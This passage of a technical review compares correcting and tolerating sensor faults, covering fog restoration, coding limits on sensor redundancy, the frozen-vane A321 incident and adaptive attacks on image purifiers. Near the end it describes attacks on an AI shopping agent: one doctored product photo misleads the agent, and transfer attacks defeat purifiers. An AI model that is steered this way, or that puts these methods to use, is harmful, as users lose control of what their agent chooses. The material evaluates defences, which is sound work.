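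The same review contains a counterexample. In a task where a network assigns every pixel to a class such as road or vegetation, matched training gave an overlap score of 31.0 without a dehazer and 36.2 with DehazeFormer. Turgeman and Tirer's result suggests that restoration can help when a network has not learned everything it could from the hazy images. That was probably the case here, since a score of 31 out of 100 is low. With SpA-GAN the score fell to 13.6, so the choice of dehazer still mattered a great deal.

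Evidence from real weather is scarcer but mostly agrees. *Robust Object Detection in Challenging Weather Conditions* (Gupta et al., 2024) tested several strategies on real driving images in bad weather. Training on real images from all kinds of weather worked best, and detection on restored images worked worst. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on real haze, the detector scored 49.3 whether it was trained on synthetic haze or given a dehazer. On real photographs taken in the dark, it scored 50.0 with neither brightening nor extra training, 47.6 when the better of two networks brightened the photographs first, and 51.6 after training on darkened images. Their best detector scored 53.2 in haze and 54.5 in the dark. It learned to restore images as a side task during training, but it never received a restored image as input.

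In an older study, *Improved Techniques for Learning to Dehaze and Beyond*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2018) found that adapting the detector and dehazing its input worked better together than either did alone. The original detector scored 45.7 on real haze. Adapting it with unlabelled images raised the score to 61.7, a dehazer alone raised it to 62.6, and both together raised it to 63.4. A different dehazer made the adapted detector slightly worse.

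### Repairing features instead of images

Thai and colleagues developed a method between correction and tolerance. It leaves both the input and the trained detector as they are, and changes the features, the internal numbers that the detector computes from each sensor before combining them. For the camera, the repair is

new feature = old feature + γ × R(old feature),

where R is a small trainable network and γ a trainable scale that starts at zero. If fog has lowered a feature from 0.8 to 0.3 and the repair adds 0.4, the rest of the detector receives 0.7. A similar module for the lidar computes several alternative versions of each feature and adds a weighted mix of their differences from the original.

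Training updates only the repair modules, and it optimizes them for detection rather than image quality. They can therefore leave damage uncorrected if it doesn't affect detection. Engineers can switch the repair off by setting γ = 0, which restores the detector's original behavior exactly.

On KITTI-C, a driving benchmark with 20 kinds of corruption at five strengths, the repair raised the average precision for cars from 73.7 to 77.0. The score on clean data stayed at about 86. More than four fifths of the total gain came from snow, rain and fog. The score rose from 34.6 to 54.7 in snow, from 42.0 to 62.2 in rain and from 45.1 to 60.3 in fog. The repair added 3.5 milliseconds to a computing time of 43.5 milliseconds.

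On nuScenes, the repair helped MoME much less, which had already been trained to handle sensor failures. Its average score under corruption rose from 62.2 to 63.2, while its clean score fell from 71.2 to 70.7. The repair did not help when the lidar delivered no data, since there were no features to repair. RoboFusion, which was built for corrupted data from the start, scored 81.7 on KITTI-C, well above the repaired detector. The comparison is loose because the systems differ in other ways, but it suggests that adding a repair to a finished detector achieves less than full training can.

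### Where tolerance fails

A model may fail on corruption that its training did not cover. MoME, for example, scored 42.4 with no lidar data but only 10.8 with crosstalk, a form of interference between lidars that puts points in the wrong place. It would have scored higher if a system that rejects bad input had detected the crosstalk and discarded the lidar data. Feature repair raised the score with crosstalk only to 16.3.

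Synthetic training data has a similar weakness. One of Zhao and colleagues' detectors scored 32 points higher than a plain detector on synthetic haze, but only 6.6 points higher on real haze. The two sets contain different photographs, so the gains are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to cast doubt on any result based only on synthetic haze.

Another drawback of tolerance is that engineers must retrain and recheck every network in a car. In *Robust ADAS* (2024), a restorer made retraining unnecessary and raised the mAP of an unchanged detector in extreme synthetic fog from 4 to 70. A retrained network can also get worse at tasks unrelated to fog, so engineers must repeat the old tests as well as add new ones. Feature repair avoids most of the retraining but little of the rechecking, because it also changes the detector's output.

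Finally, a tolerant model gives no signal that the sensor is failing. In the drone tests, fog mainly caused missed drones, while false detections stayed rare. The rest of the system receives the same empty list whether the sky is clear or fog hides the drones. Thai and colleagues' repair modules do react to damage: their camera changes are about four times as large under noise as on clean images. This could perhaps serve as a warning, but they caution that a related signal in the lidar module is not a calibrated measure of sensor health. Without a separate monitor, a fault may go unreported for as long as the model copes with it.

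### A test that would settle the choice

Most published comparisons give one side an advantage. A restorer in front of a detector trained on clear images competes against a detector that knows fog, or both train on the same synthetic fog that appears in the test. A fair test would compare three systems:

- a detector trained on damaged images, which receives them unchanged;
- a detector of the same design, trained on restored versions of those images and placed behind the restorer;
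- a detector trained only on clear images, placed behind the same restorer.

All three systems should have the same labelled images and the same total computing budget, including any computing the restorer uses. The test images should come from real fog, rain and dirt, and should include some kinds of damage that appear in none of the training data. The researchers should set the systems to the same false alarm rate, count how many road users each one misses, and then test each one's driving in simulation.

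The test would need about 13,500 road users per system to distinguish a miss rate of 10% from one of 9% if each system were tested on different road users, or fewer if all three were tested on the same images. If the second system missed clearly fewer road users than the first, restoration would be worth using even for developers who can retrain. If the two tied, restoration would be useful mainly for models that are too expensive to retrain, and the third system's result would show how much safety is lost by not retraining them. The unfamiliar kinds of damage matter most, because a restorer and a tolerant detector may both fail on them, and the system would then need another sensor or a fallback.

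## How much redundancy correction needs

When the camera gives a distance of 56 m and the radar 18.5 m, at least one of them is wrong, but correcting the error takes more evidence than detecting it. The theory of error-correcting codes, which engineers developed for computers and telephone lines, shows how much more evidence correction needs.

### Detecting an error and locating it

Hamming (1950), in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*, addressed large computing machines that had to perform a huge number of operations without a single error in the result. He added extra digits, chosen so that only some combinations are valid. Likewise, only some combinations of readings from redundant sensors are valid. If three sensors measure the same distance, (18, 18, 18) is a valid set of readings and (18, 18, 56) is not.

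Let d be the smallest number of readings in which two different valid sets can differ. For three sensors measuring the same distance, d is 3, because two different distances, such as 18 and 56 m, give different readings on all three. Turning one valid set into another requires changing at least d readings, so software can always detect up to d − 1 wrong readings.

The software corrects the readings by picking the valid set that differs from them in the fewest places. If any two valid sets differ in at least d places and t readings are wrong, the true set differs from the readings in t places, and every other valid set differs from them in at least d − t. The choice is certain to be right only when t is smaller than d − t, so the software can always correct up to (d − 1)/2 wrong readings, rounded down.

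If readings are missing instead of wrong, the software can fill in up to d − 1 of them, because it does not have to find out which places to ignore. For sensors that all measure the same quantity, d is simply the number of sensors:

| Sensors | Wrong readings it can always detect | Wrong readings it can always correct | Missing readings it can fill in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
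| 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

A system cannot get maximum detection and maximum correction from the same set of sensors. With three sensors, software that only detects errors will catch any two wrong readings. Software that also corrects them will accept two wrong readings if they match, and will replace the right reading with the wrong value. A fourth sensor prevents this when two readings are wrong, because the software can correct a single wrong reading and stop when the sensors split two against two.

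Two sensors are not enough because they give only one difference. Here it is 37.5 m, and it would be the same whether the camera read 37.5 m too high or the radar 37.5 m too low. Three sensors a, b and c give two differences, a − b and a − c. An error of f in a changes both by f, an error in b changes only a − b, and an error in c changes only a − c, so the pattern identifies the bad sensor if only one is wrong. But if b and c are both wrong by f, both differences change by −f, as if a alone were wrong by −f.

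Real sensors never agree exactly, which makes small errors slow to locate. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) considers three noisy sensors, one of which an attacker may control. Its method looks for a pair of sensors whose readings, over a long enough period, both fit the Kalman filter estimate computed from that pair. If each sensor has a typical error of 0.5 m, two healthy sensors typically differ by 0.7 m. An error of 38 m is then obvious in a single comparison, but a false offset of 1 m hardly stands out. Averaging 25 comparisons shrinks the typical difference to 0.14 m and makes the 1 m offset obvious. At ten readings a second, this takes 2.5 seconds, but the car in the example has only 2.0 seconds before it hits the car ahead.

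### Four, five and six satellites

Satellite navigation follows the same pattern with more unknowns. A receiver has to solve for its three coordinates and its clock error, and each satellite gives it one measurement. With a single constellation such as GPS, a receiver needs four satellites to compute a position, five to detect one faulty satellite, and six to exclude it (Joerger and Pervan, 2016, *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM*).

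Any four measurements normally determine all four unknowns, so two different positions can agree on at most three measurements and must differ on all the rest. With n satellites, d is therefore n − 3, which gives 1 for four satellites, 2 for five and 3 for six. More generally, if any m readings are enough to determine the unknowns, detecting q faults takes m + q readings and correcting them takes m + 2q.

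Aircraft will often have far more than six satellites in view. Joerger and Pervan expect the four global constellations to provide 25 to 35 together, compared with about five to ten each alone. Faults are also more frequent with more satellites. Excluding a faulty satellite lets the aircraft continue its approach, but adds a risk of excluding the wrong one. Cars have much less redundancy. On the small test car of Tsai and colleagues, the camera and lidar are enough to detect a fault but not to identify which sensor caused it, so the software has to assume that it was the camera.

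### Sensors on a moving machine

Motion provides additional evidence, since a sensor that measures position at two moments also reveals speed. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how far this helps. They describe the machine by two equations:

next state = A × state

readings = C × state + false values

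A and C are tables of known numbers, and the false values can be anything on the attacked sensors and are zero on the others. Fawzi and colleagues proved that software can recover the state after T steps, whichever q sensors the attacker chose, exactly when every nonzero z satisfies

|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CA^(T−1)z)| > 2q.

z is the difference between two possible states, and supp lists the sensors that show this difference. The left side counts the sensors that would ever read differently in the two states. Its smallest value is again d, so the condition is the coding limit in another form.

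Software can therefore never guarantee to correct half or more of the sensors. For almost all choices of A and C, the limit is the largest whole number of sensors below half, which is one out of three or four and two out of five. Taking readings over more time steps can raise the limit only until the number of steps equals the number of variables in the state.

"Almost all" is a mathematical term, and real machines are often exceptions. Suppose a car has two sensors for the gap ahead and one for the closing speed. The gap is 18 m, but one gap sensor has a constant offset of 10 m and reads 28 m. The speed sensor would read the same at either distance, so only two sensors have readings that depend on the gap. Correcting one false gap sensor takes more than two such sensors, so the car cannot do it, even with three sensors in total. A third gap sensor would solve the problem, but a second speed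 sensor would not.

Checking a large system for such weak spots is slow because the straightforward method may have to examine every subset of the sensors, about a million subsets for 20 sensors. Finding the smallest set of bad sensors that explains the readings is also hard in general, so Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster method that minimises the total size of the residuals. When several sensors measure one quantity at the same moment, this method picks the middle reading, a voting rule that many machines already use.

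Mishra and colleagues give the same limit in terms of sparse observability. A system is θ-sparse observable if removing any θ sensors still leaves enough to determine the state. If θ is the largest such number, d = θ + 1, so the software can detect up to θ false sensors and correct fewer than (θ + 1)/2.

One of their examples has five sensors, any two of which determine the state, so θ = 3 and d = 4. Suppose two states, X and Y, give the same reading on sensor 1 and different readings on the other four. Sensors 2 and 3 report what they would in state X, and sensors 4 and 5 report what they would in state Y. Either the state is X and the attacker controls sensors 4 and 5, or the state is Y and the attacker controls sensors 2 and 3. Both explanations fit all five readings, so no algorithm can determine the state from them.

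These limits do not contradict DeLorean's success in simulated drone missions with every type of sensor under attack. DeLorean starts from a state that it saved before the attack, while Fawzi and colleagues assume no such knowledge. A trusted recent state works like an additional healthy sensor for a short time, but it helps little if a slow drift has already corrupted it.

### Correcting a false majority

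*State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (Liu, April 2025) appears to exceed the limit. Liu describes two methods for recovering a machine's exact state when more than half of its sensors give false readings, and calls the earlier conditions too conservative.

If an attacker controls s out of q sensors, Liu's approach lists candidate states by leaving out every possible group of s sensors in turn and computing the state from the rest. One of these groups contains exactly the attacked sensors, so the true state is always on the list, provided that the remaining sensors determine it. Liu treats this as proof that the state is correctable, but then acknowledges that if the true state appears only once, there is no way to tell from the list which entry to choose.

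The first method therefore leaves out more sensors than the attacker controls and looks for a state that several groups of the remaining sensors share. In Liu's example, four of six sensors are false, and each sensor can determine the whole state alone over four time steps, which gives six candidate states. The two healthy sensors produce the same state, while the four false ones produce four different states, so the software picks the state that occurs twice.

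The false readings disagree because Liu added an unrelated error to each sensor. An attacker who controls four sensors could instead choose one false state, simulate how it would change over time, and make each sensor report the matching reading. The false state would then appear four times and the true one twice. Liu's second method, which checks whether each candidate state follows the equation of motion, would also fail because the simulated state follows it.

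Liu recognises that such coordinated attacks defeat both methods but considers them very hard, because the attacker has to know the system's numbers and solve the right equations. That seems too optimistic, because researchers in this field usually assume that the attacker knows the system, and an attacker who does can find a solution simply by running a simulation.

Liu also shows that the first method is certain to work if healthy groups make up more than half of the list. This can never hold when half or more of the sensors are false, because there are then at least as many groups made up entirely of false sensors as healthy groups. The guarantee therefore does not extend past the old limit. The method may still be useful without the guarantee when faults are unrelated, because four broken sensors are unlikely to agree on one wrong state by chance.

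### The same factor of two for images

A system can check sensor readings against one another, but a detector that guards an image classifier often has only the image. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting a manipulated image is closer in difficulty to classifying it correctly than many researchers had thought. They had assumed that detection was much easier.

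In this work a detector is a classifier that may also reject its input. It is robust on an image up to a distance ε if it labels the clean image correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either rejects it or gives the right label. The distance could be the largest change to any pixel, say 8 brightness levels out of 255. Tramèr showed how to turn any such detector into a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to ε/2, here 4 levels:

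1. Run the detector on the image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within 4 levels of it for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image.

Suppose the attacker has changed a clean image by at most 4 levels. The search will find an image that the detector accepts, because the detector accepts the clean image, which lies within 4 levels of the changed one. Any image the search finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 levels from the clean image. Within that distance the detector either rejects an image or gives it the right label, so the accepted image has the right label.

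The procedure corrects a rejected image by replacing it with a nearby acceptable one, much as Hamming's method replaces invalid digits with the nearest valid set. The proof also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust up to 4 levels yields a detector that is robust up to 8 if the detector rejects every image with a differently labelled neighbour within 4 levels. This detector also rejects some clean images.

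The search is far too slow to be a practical defence. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and with nine possible values for each there are about 10^2931 images to check. Tramèr instead uses the procedure to judge whether published claims are plausible, because the classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and a shortage of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power. Nobody has proved this last point, which is an observation about current methods.

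Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One detector was reported to handle 75% of images correctly at a distance of 2.9, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. This implied a classifier that would be right on 75% of images at a distance of 1.45, where the best existing classifier was right on 30%. The detectors' developers had mostly tested them against fixed attacks, not against attackers who knew about the detector, and later work broke many of the detectors.

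Defences with a mathematical guarantee give a fairer comparison. The best guaranteed classifier in the audit was right on 39% of images with changes of up to 4 levels, and the best guaranteed detector handled 37% with changes of up to 8. When those limits were doubled to 8 and 16 levels, the figures were 33% and 32%. Detection's advantage here is that it tolerates changes twice as large at a similar success rate, which is about what the theorem predicts.

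This weakens one argument for rejection, which is that a system can notice a bad input without knowing the right answer. The argument holds for a dead sensor or thick fog. It is weaker for small deliberate changes to an image, because a detector that catches them all already has nearly enough information to undo the smaller ones. Rejection still has a practical advantage, because a fast detector might exist where no fast corrector does.

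The theorem does not cover stickers, because the usual measure of a sticker's size, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, is not the kind of distance the proof requires. It also does not rule out a good detector that has extra evidence. A detector that compares the camera image with radar can be very robust to changes in the image, but a classifier that uses the radar can be too.

### Two vanes frozen at the same angle

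The coding limits hold for any pattern of errors, but their practical value depends on how many errors occur together. A system with three sensors can correct one error, so designers use three if they believe that two will almost never fail on the same flight. But two sensors failed within a minute of each other on a Lufthansa flight from Bilbao to Munich on 5 November 2014.

The aircraft, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board, had three vanes that measured the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing. If this angle gets too large, the wing loses lift. The flight computers therefore push the nose down when the measured angle exceeds a limit, and the limit falls as the aircraft flies faster. According to Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU (2015), the computers compared each vane's reading with the average of all three and rejected any vane whose reading was too far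 from it. As long as they accepted vanes 1 and 2, they used only those two to control the aircraft and used vane 3 as a check.

The aircraft took off in rain at 07:48. Vane 1 stuck at 07:56 and vane 2 at 07:57, at recorded angles of 4.2 and 4.6 degrees. Airbus concluded from the flight data that both had frozen at an outside temperature of −35 °C. For several minutes the false values did no harm, because they were close to the true angle in the climb. But as the aircraft gained speed, the limit fell, and by 08:03:52 it was 4.2 degrees, 0.3 degrees below the angle that the computers had calculated. The co-pilot switched off the autopilot at that moment, and the computers pushed the nose down.

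The co-pilot pulled the stick back as far as three quarters of its range, but the aircraft's descent rate still reached 4,000 feet a minute. The captain took over and pulled the stick fully back, which stopped the descent. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*.

The computers rejected vane 3, the only one that worked, at 08:04:54, about a minute after the dive began. Its reading had moved too far from the others, presumably because the true angle had fallen as the aircraft sped up. When two wrong readings are equal and the third is right, the right one is always twice as far from the average as the others. If the frozen vanes read 4.5 degrees and the working one 1.5, the average is 3.5, and the distances are 1, 1 and 2 degrees. The disagreement was the best available evidence that something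 was wrong, but the computers used it to reject the working vane. The rejection did not start the dive, since vane 3 had no part in controlling the aircraft.

The mistaken diagnosis also misled the crew and the technicians on the ground. The aircraft's fault display showed vane 3 as faulty, so the technicians advised the crew to switch off the unit that processed its data. This made no difference, and the crew switched it on again. The technicians later looked at the values from all three vanes and suggested that 1 and 2 might be frozen. At 08:59 the crew switched off unit 2. Since the computers had already rejected unit 3, they no longer had two usable sources and turned off the automatic protection. The captain, who had been holding the stick back for almost an hour, could let go, and the autopilot worked again.

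In coding terms, three vanes give d = 3, so the computers could have detected two errors or corrected one, and their designers had chosen to correct. A month later, Airbus issued an emergency procedure that gave up correction. Pilots with these symptoms were to switch off two of the three units, so that the computers would drop the protection and stop acting on an angle they could not verify.

Frozen vanes had already contributed to a fatal accident in November 2008, when an Airbus A320 crashed near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. According to Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the French investigators' findings, the crew did not know ice had blocked the sensors when they lost control during low-speed checks. AINonline's *A320 accident crew did not notice jammed AOA probes* (2010) reports that technicians had rinsed the aircraft without properly protecting the sensors, and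 that water had entered two of them and later frozen. This was a common-cause fault, in which one event made supposedly independent sensors fail in the same way.

Sensors are much more likely to fail together if even a small share of their failures have a common cause. Suppose each of three vanes freezes on one flight in 10,000. If they freeze independently, two will freeze together on about three flights in 100 million. If instead one freeze in 20 has a cause that also affects another vane, vanes will freeze together on at least five flights in a million, more than 160 times as often. A fourth vane of the same type would do little to protect against these shared causes.

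### Testing for independence

Service records provide the most direct test of whether vanes freeze independently. In a million flights with the vanes above, operators should see about 300 single freezes and, if freezes are independent, only 0.03 double ones, so even one double freeze would be strong evidence against independence. Confirming independence takes many more flights. If no double freeze occurs in N flights, the true rate could still be as high as 3/N (at 95% confidence), so showing that it is below one in ten million takes 30 million flights without one. After the A321 incident, the BFU began to study operators' data on how often vanes had stuck, though the operators had used different methods to find such cases.

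The records should also include the conditions, because sensors that usually seem independent can fail together in bad conditions. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of obstacles. If the misses were independent, both sensors would miss the same obstacle one time in 10,000. But if 2% of the driving takes place in thick fog, where each sensor misses 40% of obstacles, both would miss about 0.32% of all obstacles because of fog alone, or 32 times as many. A test in clear weather would not reveal these shared failures.

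Engineers can also test for common-cause failures by soaking and freezing all the sensors at once, shaking them together or interrupting a shared power supply. Such tests cover only the causes that someone has thought of. Before 2008, engineers could have tested for bad rinsing only if someone had imagined it, and after the A321 incident, laboratory examination of all three vanes found no dirt, damage or defect that could explain the blockage.

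Using different kinds of sensor protects against some unforeseen causes of failure. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0087* (2015), from the European aviation regulator, required airlines to replace certain vanes that seemed more vulnerable to bad weather. It still allowed one of the older types in the standby position, so some aircraft could fly with two makes of vane. EASA's stated aim was to remove the vulnerable vanes from the two main positions, but mixing makes also makes it less likely that all three vanes will freeze in the same rain. Both makes are still exposed to that rain, and adding a sensor that works on a different principle would further reduce the chance of them all failing together.

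To justify correction, designers need an estimate of how often it will go wrong, including the cases where several sensors fail together. Joerger and Pervan's method for satellite navigation is a good model. For every fault that the designers consider, including faults that affect several satellites, it multiplies the probability of the fault by the probability that one of two things follows:

- The software does not notice the fault, and the position is dangerously wrong.
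- The software notices the fault and excludes some measurements, but the position is still dangerously wrong.

The method then adds up the results. Nobody knows how large a future fault will be, so the method assumes each fault has the most harmful size possible. It also reserves part of the permitted risk for combinations of faults too rare to analyse one by one.

If every double freeze is dangerous, the method gives a risk of at least five in a million flights for the imaginary vanes. If the permitted risk were one in ten million, the risk with voting would be at least 50 times the limit. A designer who assumed that the vanes freeze independently would have calculated a risk of three in 100 million and approved the system.

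Designers who lack reliable figures can at least count all sensors that one plausible event could corrupt as a single sensor. In clear weather, a car that measures the distance ahead with a camera, a lidar and a radar then has three sensors, which is enough to correct one of them. In thick fog, the camera and the lidar count as one because fog can corrupt both. The car can still detect when they disagree with the radar, but it should not let them outvote the radar.

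## Whether correction withstands an attacker who knows about it

Unlike ice, which blocks whichever vanes it happens to reach, an attacker can learn which sensors a system compares and how much disagreement it tolerates, then choose false data that the correction will let through. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. Most of the evidence on such attacks comes from research on purification, a type of correction meant to remove perturbations that an attacker has added to an input, usually a photograph.

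### Drowning the perturbation in noise

Most recent purifiers use a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a realistic image in small steps. A purifier starts from the suspect image instead of pure noise:

1. It adds enough random noise to the image to drown a small perturbation.
2. The diffusion model removes the noise step by step, moving the image towards what its training images looked like.
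3. The classifier or detector receives the result.

The formula for the first step is

noised image = √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise.

Brightness runs from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the image survives. After dividing by √a, the noise has a typical size of √((1 − a)/a) relative to the image. Suppose an attacker has changed each pixel by 8 of 255 brightness levels, and a pedestrian's coat differs from the road by 60 levels.

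| a | Noise, in brightness levels | Attack relative to noise | Coat relative to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 29 | 0.27 | 2.05 |
| 0.8 | 64 | 0.13 | 0.94 |
| 0.3 | 195 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

Adding more noise weakens the attack and the scene by the same factor. The denoiser can often still recover the coat, because many neighbouring pixels differ from the road in the same direction and because its training images contain many people. Faint details are harder to recover. In the fog example, the coat differed from the road by only 6 levels, less than the attack in this table, so a purifier strong enough to remove the attack might also remove the pedestrian.

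The denoiser can also return an image of something else. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, call this purification error and illustrate it with two groups of data points, one around 1 and the other around −1. With a = 0.8, a point at 1 moves to 0.89 plus noise of 0.45, and lands on the wrong side of zero about 2% of the time. With a = 0.3, this happens 26% of the time. The denoiser then tends to move the point to the wrong group.

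### Why early tests overstated the defences

The first purifiers were ordinary image operations. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) describes how one group argued that JPEG compression was a very effective defence, and another bypassed it completely with an attack that took the compression into account. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that many published defences, including input transformations, mostly just made attacks harder to compute. DiffPure, the best-known diffusion purifier, followed in 2022. Its developers reported 70.6% accuracy on attacked images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

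To find a harmful perturbation, attack software needs the gradient, which measures how the model's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. With a purifier in front of the model, the software has to calculate the gradient back through every denoising step, and storing all the intermediate results can take more memory than a graphics card has. Testers therefore used approximate gradients. But a poor approximation sends the search in the wrong direction, and if the attack fails for this reason, the defence looks stronger than it is.

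In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) solved the memory problem by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, which roughly doubles the computing time. They tested DiffPure on 510 CIFAR-10 images, with changes of up to 8 levels per pixel. The table compares their results with the original result.

| Test of DiffPure | Accuracy on attacked images |
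|---|---|
| Gradient that ignores the purifier | 86.1% |
| The developers' own test, with an approximate gradient | 70.6% |
| DiffAttack, a later approximate test, rechecked by Du and colleagues | 61.6% |
| Exact gradient | 42.8% |

Without an attack, accuracy was 93%. With another kind of purifier, accuracy was 49.8% when the attack used a gradient that ignored the purifier, and 6.1% when it used the exact gradient. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, DiffPure's reported accuracy was 40.9% and 44.4% with two different classifiers, and the exact gradient lowered these to 22% and 34%. The last two figures come from 100 images and have a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the drop from 44.4% to 34% could partly be chance.

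Randomness is another source of error, because a diffusion purifier gives a slightly different image each time it runs. When Du and colleagues repeated an attack three times on the same 60 images, accuracy ranged from 48% to 58% with one purification per image, and from 55% to 58% when averaged over 50. Careless handling of randomness can also make a defence look too weak. The DiffAttack paper reported 46.9% accuracy for DiffPure, but this rose to 61.6% when Du and colleagues rechecked the attack with 50 purifications per image. They warn that counting an attack as successful after one unlucky run overstates the attack's effectiveness.

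Some recent claims still rest on approximate tests. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports 67.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for its own purifier and 42.2% for DiffPure, but under different attacks. The higher figure comes from an attack with an approximate gradient, and DiffPure scored 86% in a test of that general type. The comparison is therefore little evidence of which purifier is stronger.

For ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues report 44.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, with changes of up to 4 levels per pixel, about two points above the best earlier purifier in their comparison. Their method adds more noise than usual, then uses a correction step to keep the result within a certain range of distances from the input, close enough to preserve the scene but far enough to remove the perturbation. It needs only 29 denoising steps, so testers can compute the gradient through all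 of them, which probably makes the figure more reliable than DiffPure's original one. The system still misclassifies more than half of the attacked images. It also takes 1.08 seconds per image on a powerful graphics card, during which a car at 50 mph travels 24 m.

### Compression that invents texture

Learned compressors are much faster. One network reduces the image to a small amount of data, and a second network rebuilds the image, ideally without the perturbation. Some compressors are trained to minimize pixel error. Others are also trained for realism, so if compression has removed the texture of a tree's leaves, they generate a new texture that looks natural.

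Räber and colleagues attacked both kinds on ImageNet with changes of up to 4 levels per pixel. They tried several adaptive attacks on most compressors, and the table gives each compressor's lowest accuracy.

| Compressor | No attack | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3% | 5.2% |
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 1.0% |
| HiFiC, a realistic counterpart of Hyperprior | 61.5% | 11.8% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 16.3% |
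| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 34.5% |

Hyperprior is an example of false robustness. An attack that used Hyperprior's own gradient left accuracy at 78.8%, about the same as without an attack. Replacing that gradient with random numbers gave almost the same accuracy, so the real gradient had contained no useful information. The attack succeeded on nearly every image when it used the gradient of a second network that imitated Hyperprior.

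CRDR's resistance looks genuine but smaller than it appears in the table, because the attacks there used only ten search steps. On a subset of 5,000 images, accuracy with high realism was 36.1% after ten steps, 23.3% after 50, 20.8% after 100 and 19.2% after 400. Accuracy had nearly stopped falling by then, so more steps of the same attack would reduce it little, though a better attack might reduce it further. With low realism, accuracy after 400 steps was 7.7%.

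Räber and colleagues think realism helps partly because the invented detail obscures the perturbation. This is a concern for safety-critical systems, because invented detail also made image restoration dangerous. A compressor that adds such detail may replace a small obstacle with road surface. The benefit also does not add to that of adversarial training, since accuracy fell for every adversarially trained classifier when the researchers put CRDR in front of it.

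### A web shop with one doctored photo

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest recent comparison between attackers who know about the defence and attackers who don't. It tests an AI agent that looks at a web page with five products and picks the one a user has asked for. The attacker alters the photo of a wrong product so that the agent chooses it. The changes, of up to 64 levels per pixel, are visible, but people can still recognise the product. The table shows the agent's accuracy on 60 attacked pages and how much each defence lowers its accuracy on clean pages.

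| Defence | Cost on clean pages | Attacker unaware of defence | Attacker aware of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise, no denoising | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion with one noise level | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| DC-4 | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4+ | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

DC-4 is a diffusion purifier that adds extra noise where the agent's model responds most strongly, and DC-4+ also uses more noise in the rest of the image. JPEG's protection depended mostly on the attacker not knowing about it. The diffusion purifiers kept much more of their protection when the attacker knew about them, and 80.8% against an informed attacker is an impressive result.

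The figure is also provisional. It comes from 60 pages, so the true value could be anywhere from 71 to 90%, and Lin and colleagues treat all their results for informed attackers as upper limits. When they let the attack run three times as long on 20 pages and added a restart, accuracy with one noise level fell from 95% to 80%, while DC-4 lost 2.5 points. They don't report this check for DC-4+, the purifier with the best result.

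In the same experiments, a noise level of 0.1 gave 51.7% accuracy against an unaware attacker and reduced accuracy on clean pages by one point. Raising the level to 0.3 gave 88.3% accuracy under attack, with a seven-point loss on clean pages. At 0.4, the loss on clean pages grew to 15.5 points and accuracy under attack fell to 81.7%, presumably because the purifier was now destroying the products too.

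SSNI, one purifier in the test, estimates how much noise each image needs, so that it can add strong noise only where necessary. The estimate hardly changed for photos with broad, smooth perturbations, because the perturbations resembled ordinary image content. SSNI's accuracy was 56.7%, compared with 75.0% for a fixed noise level that reduced accuracy on clean pages by the same amount.

Purifying only part of the image didn't help either. Purifying just the product photos reduced clean accuracy about as much as purifying the whole page, because the attacker changes the same pixels the agent needs. Text is especially easy to damage. Shrinking photographs to the size that a diffusion model expects, as some purifiers do, lowered scores by 35.7 points on questions about text in the picture. A car that has to read road signs would face the same problem.

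### One attack against eight purifiers

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps a manufacturer to keep its purifier secret. They computed perturbations against a simple stand-in purifier with three denoising steps, then tried the same images unchanged on eight other purifiers. The test used 500 photographs and changes of up to 4 levels per pixel.

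An ordinary attack that ignored purification fooled the system protected by DiffPure on 6.0% of the images, while the attack computed on the stand-in fooled it on 63.6%. Across the eight purifiers, which included blurring and JPEG compression as well as diffusion, the stand-in attack's success rate ranged from 58.0% to 96.2% and averaged 79.5%. The attacker knew the classifier, which was the same in every system. The attack would probably succeed less often if the attacker had to guess the classifier too.

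Wang and colleagues also tested what purifiers do to a perturbation by adding small random changes to images and recording how each pixel of the purified image responded. If purification removed the changes, the output would stay the same each time. But more pixels shifted consistently in one direction, however the input had changed, than stayed the same. The researchers conclude that purifiers rarely reverse a perturbation to recover the original image and more often smooth it into something else. Even when a purified image leads to the right label, it is therefore not a reliable record of what the camera would have seen without the perturbation.

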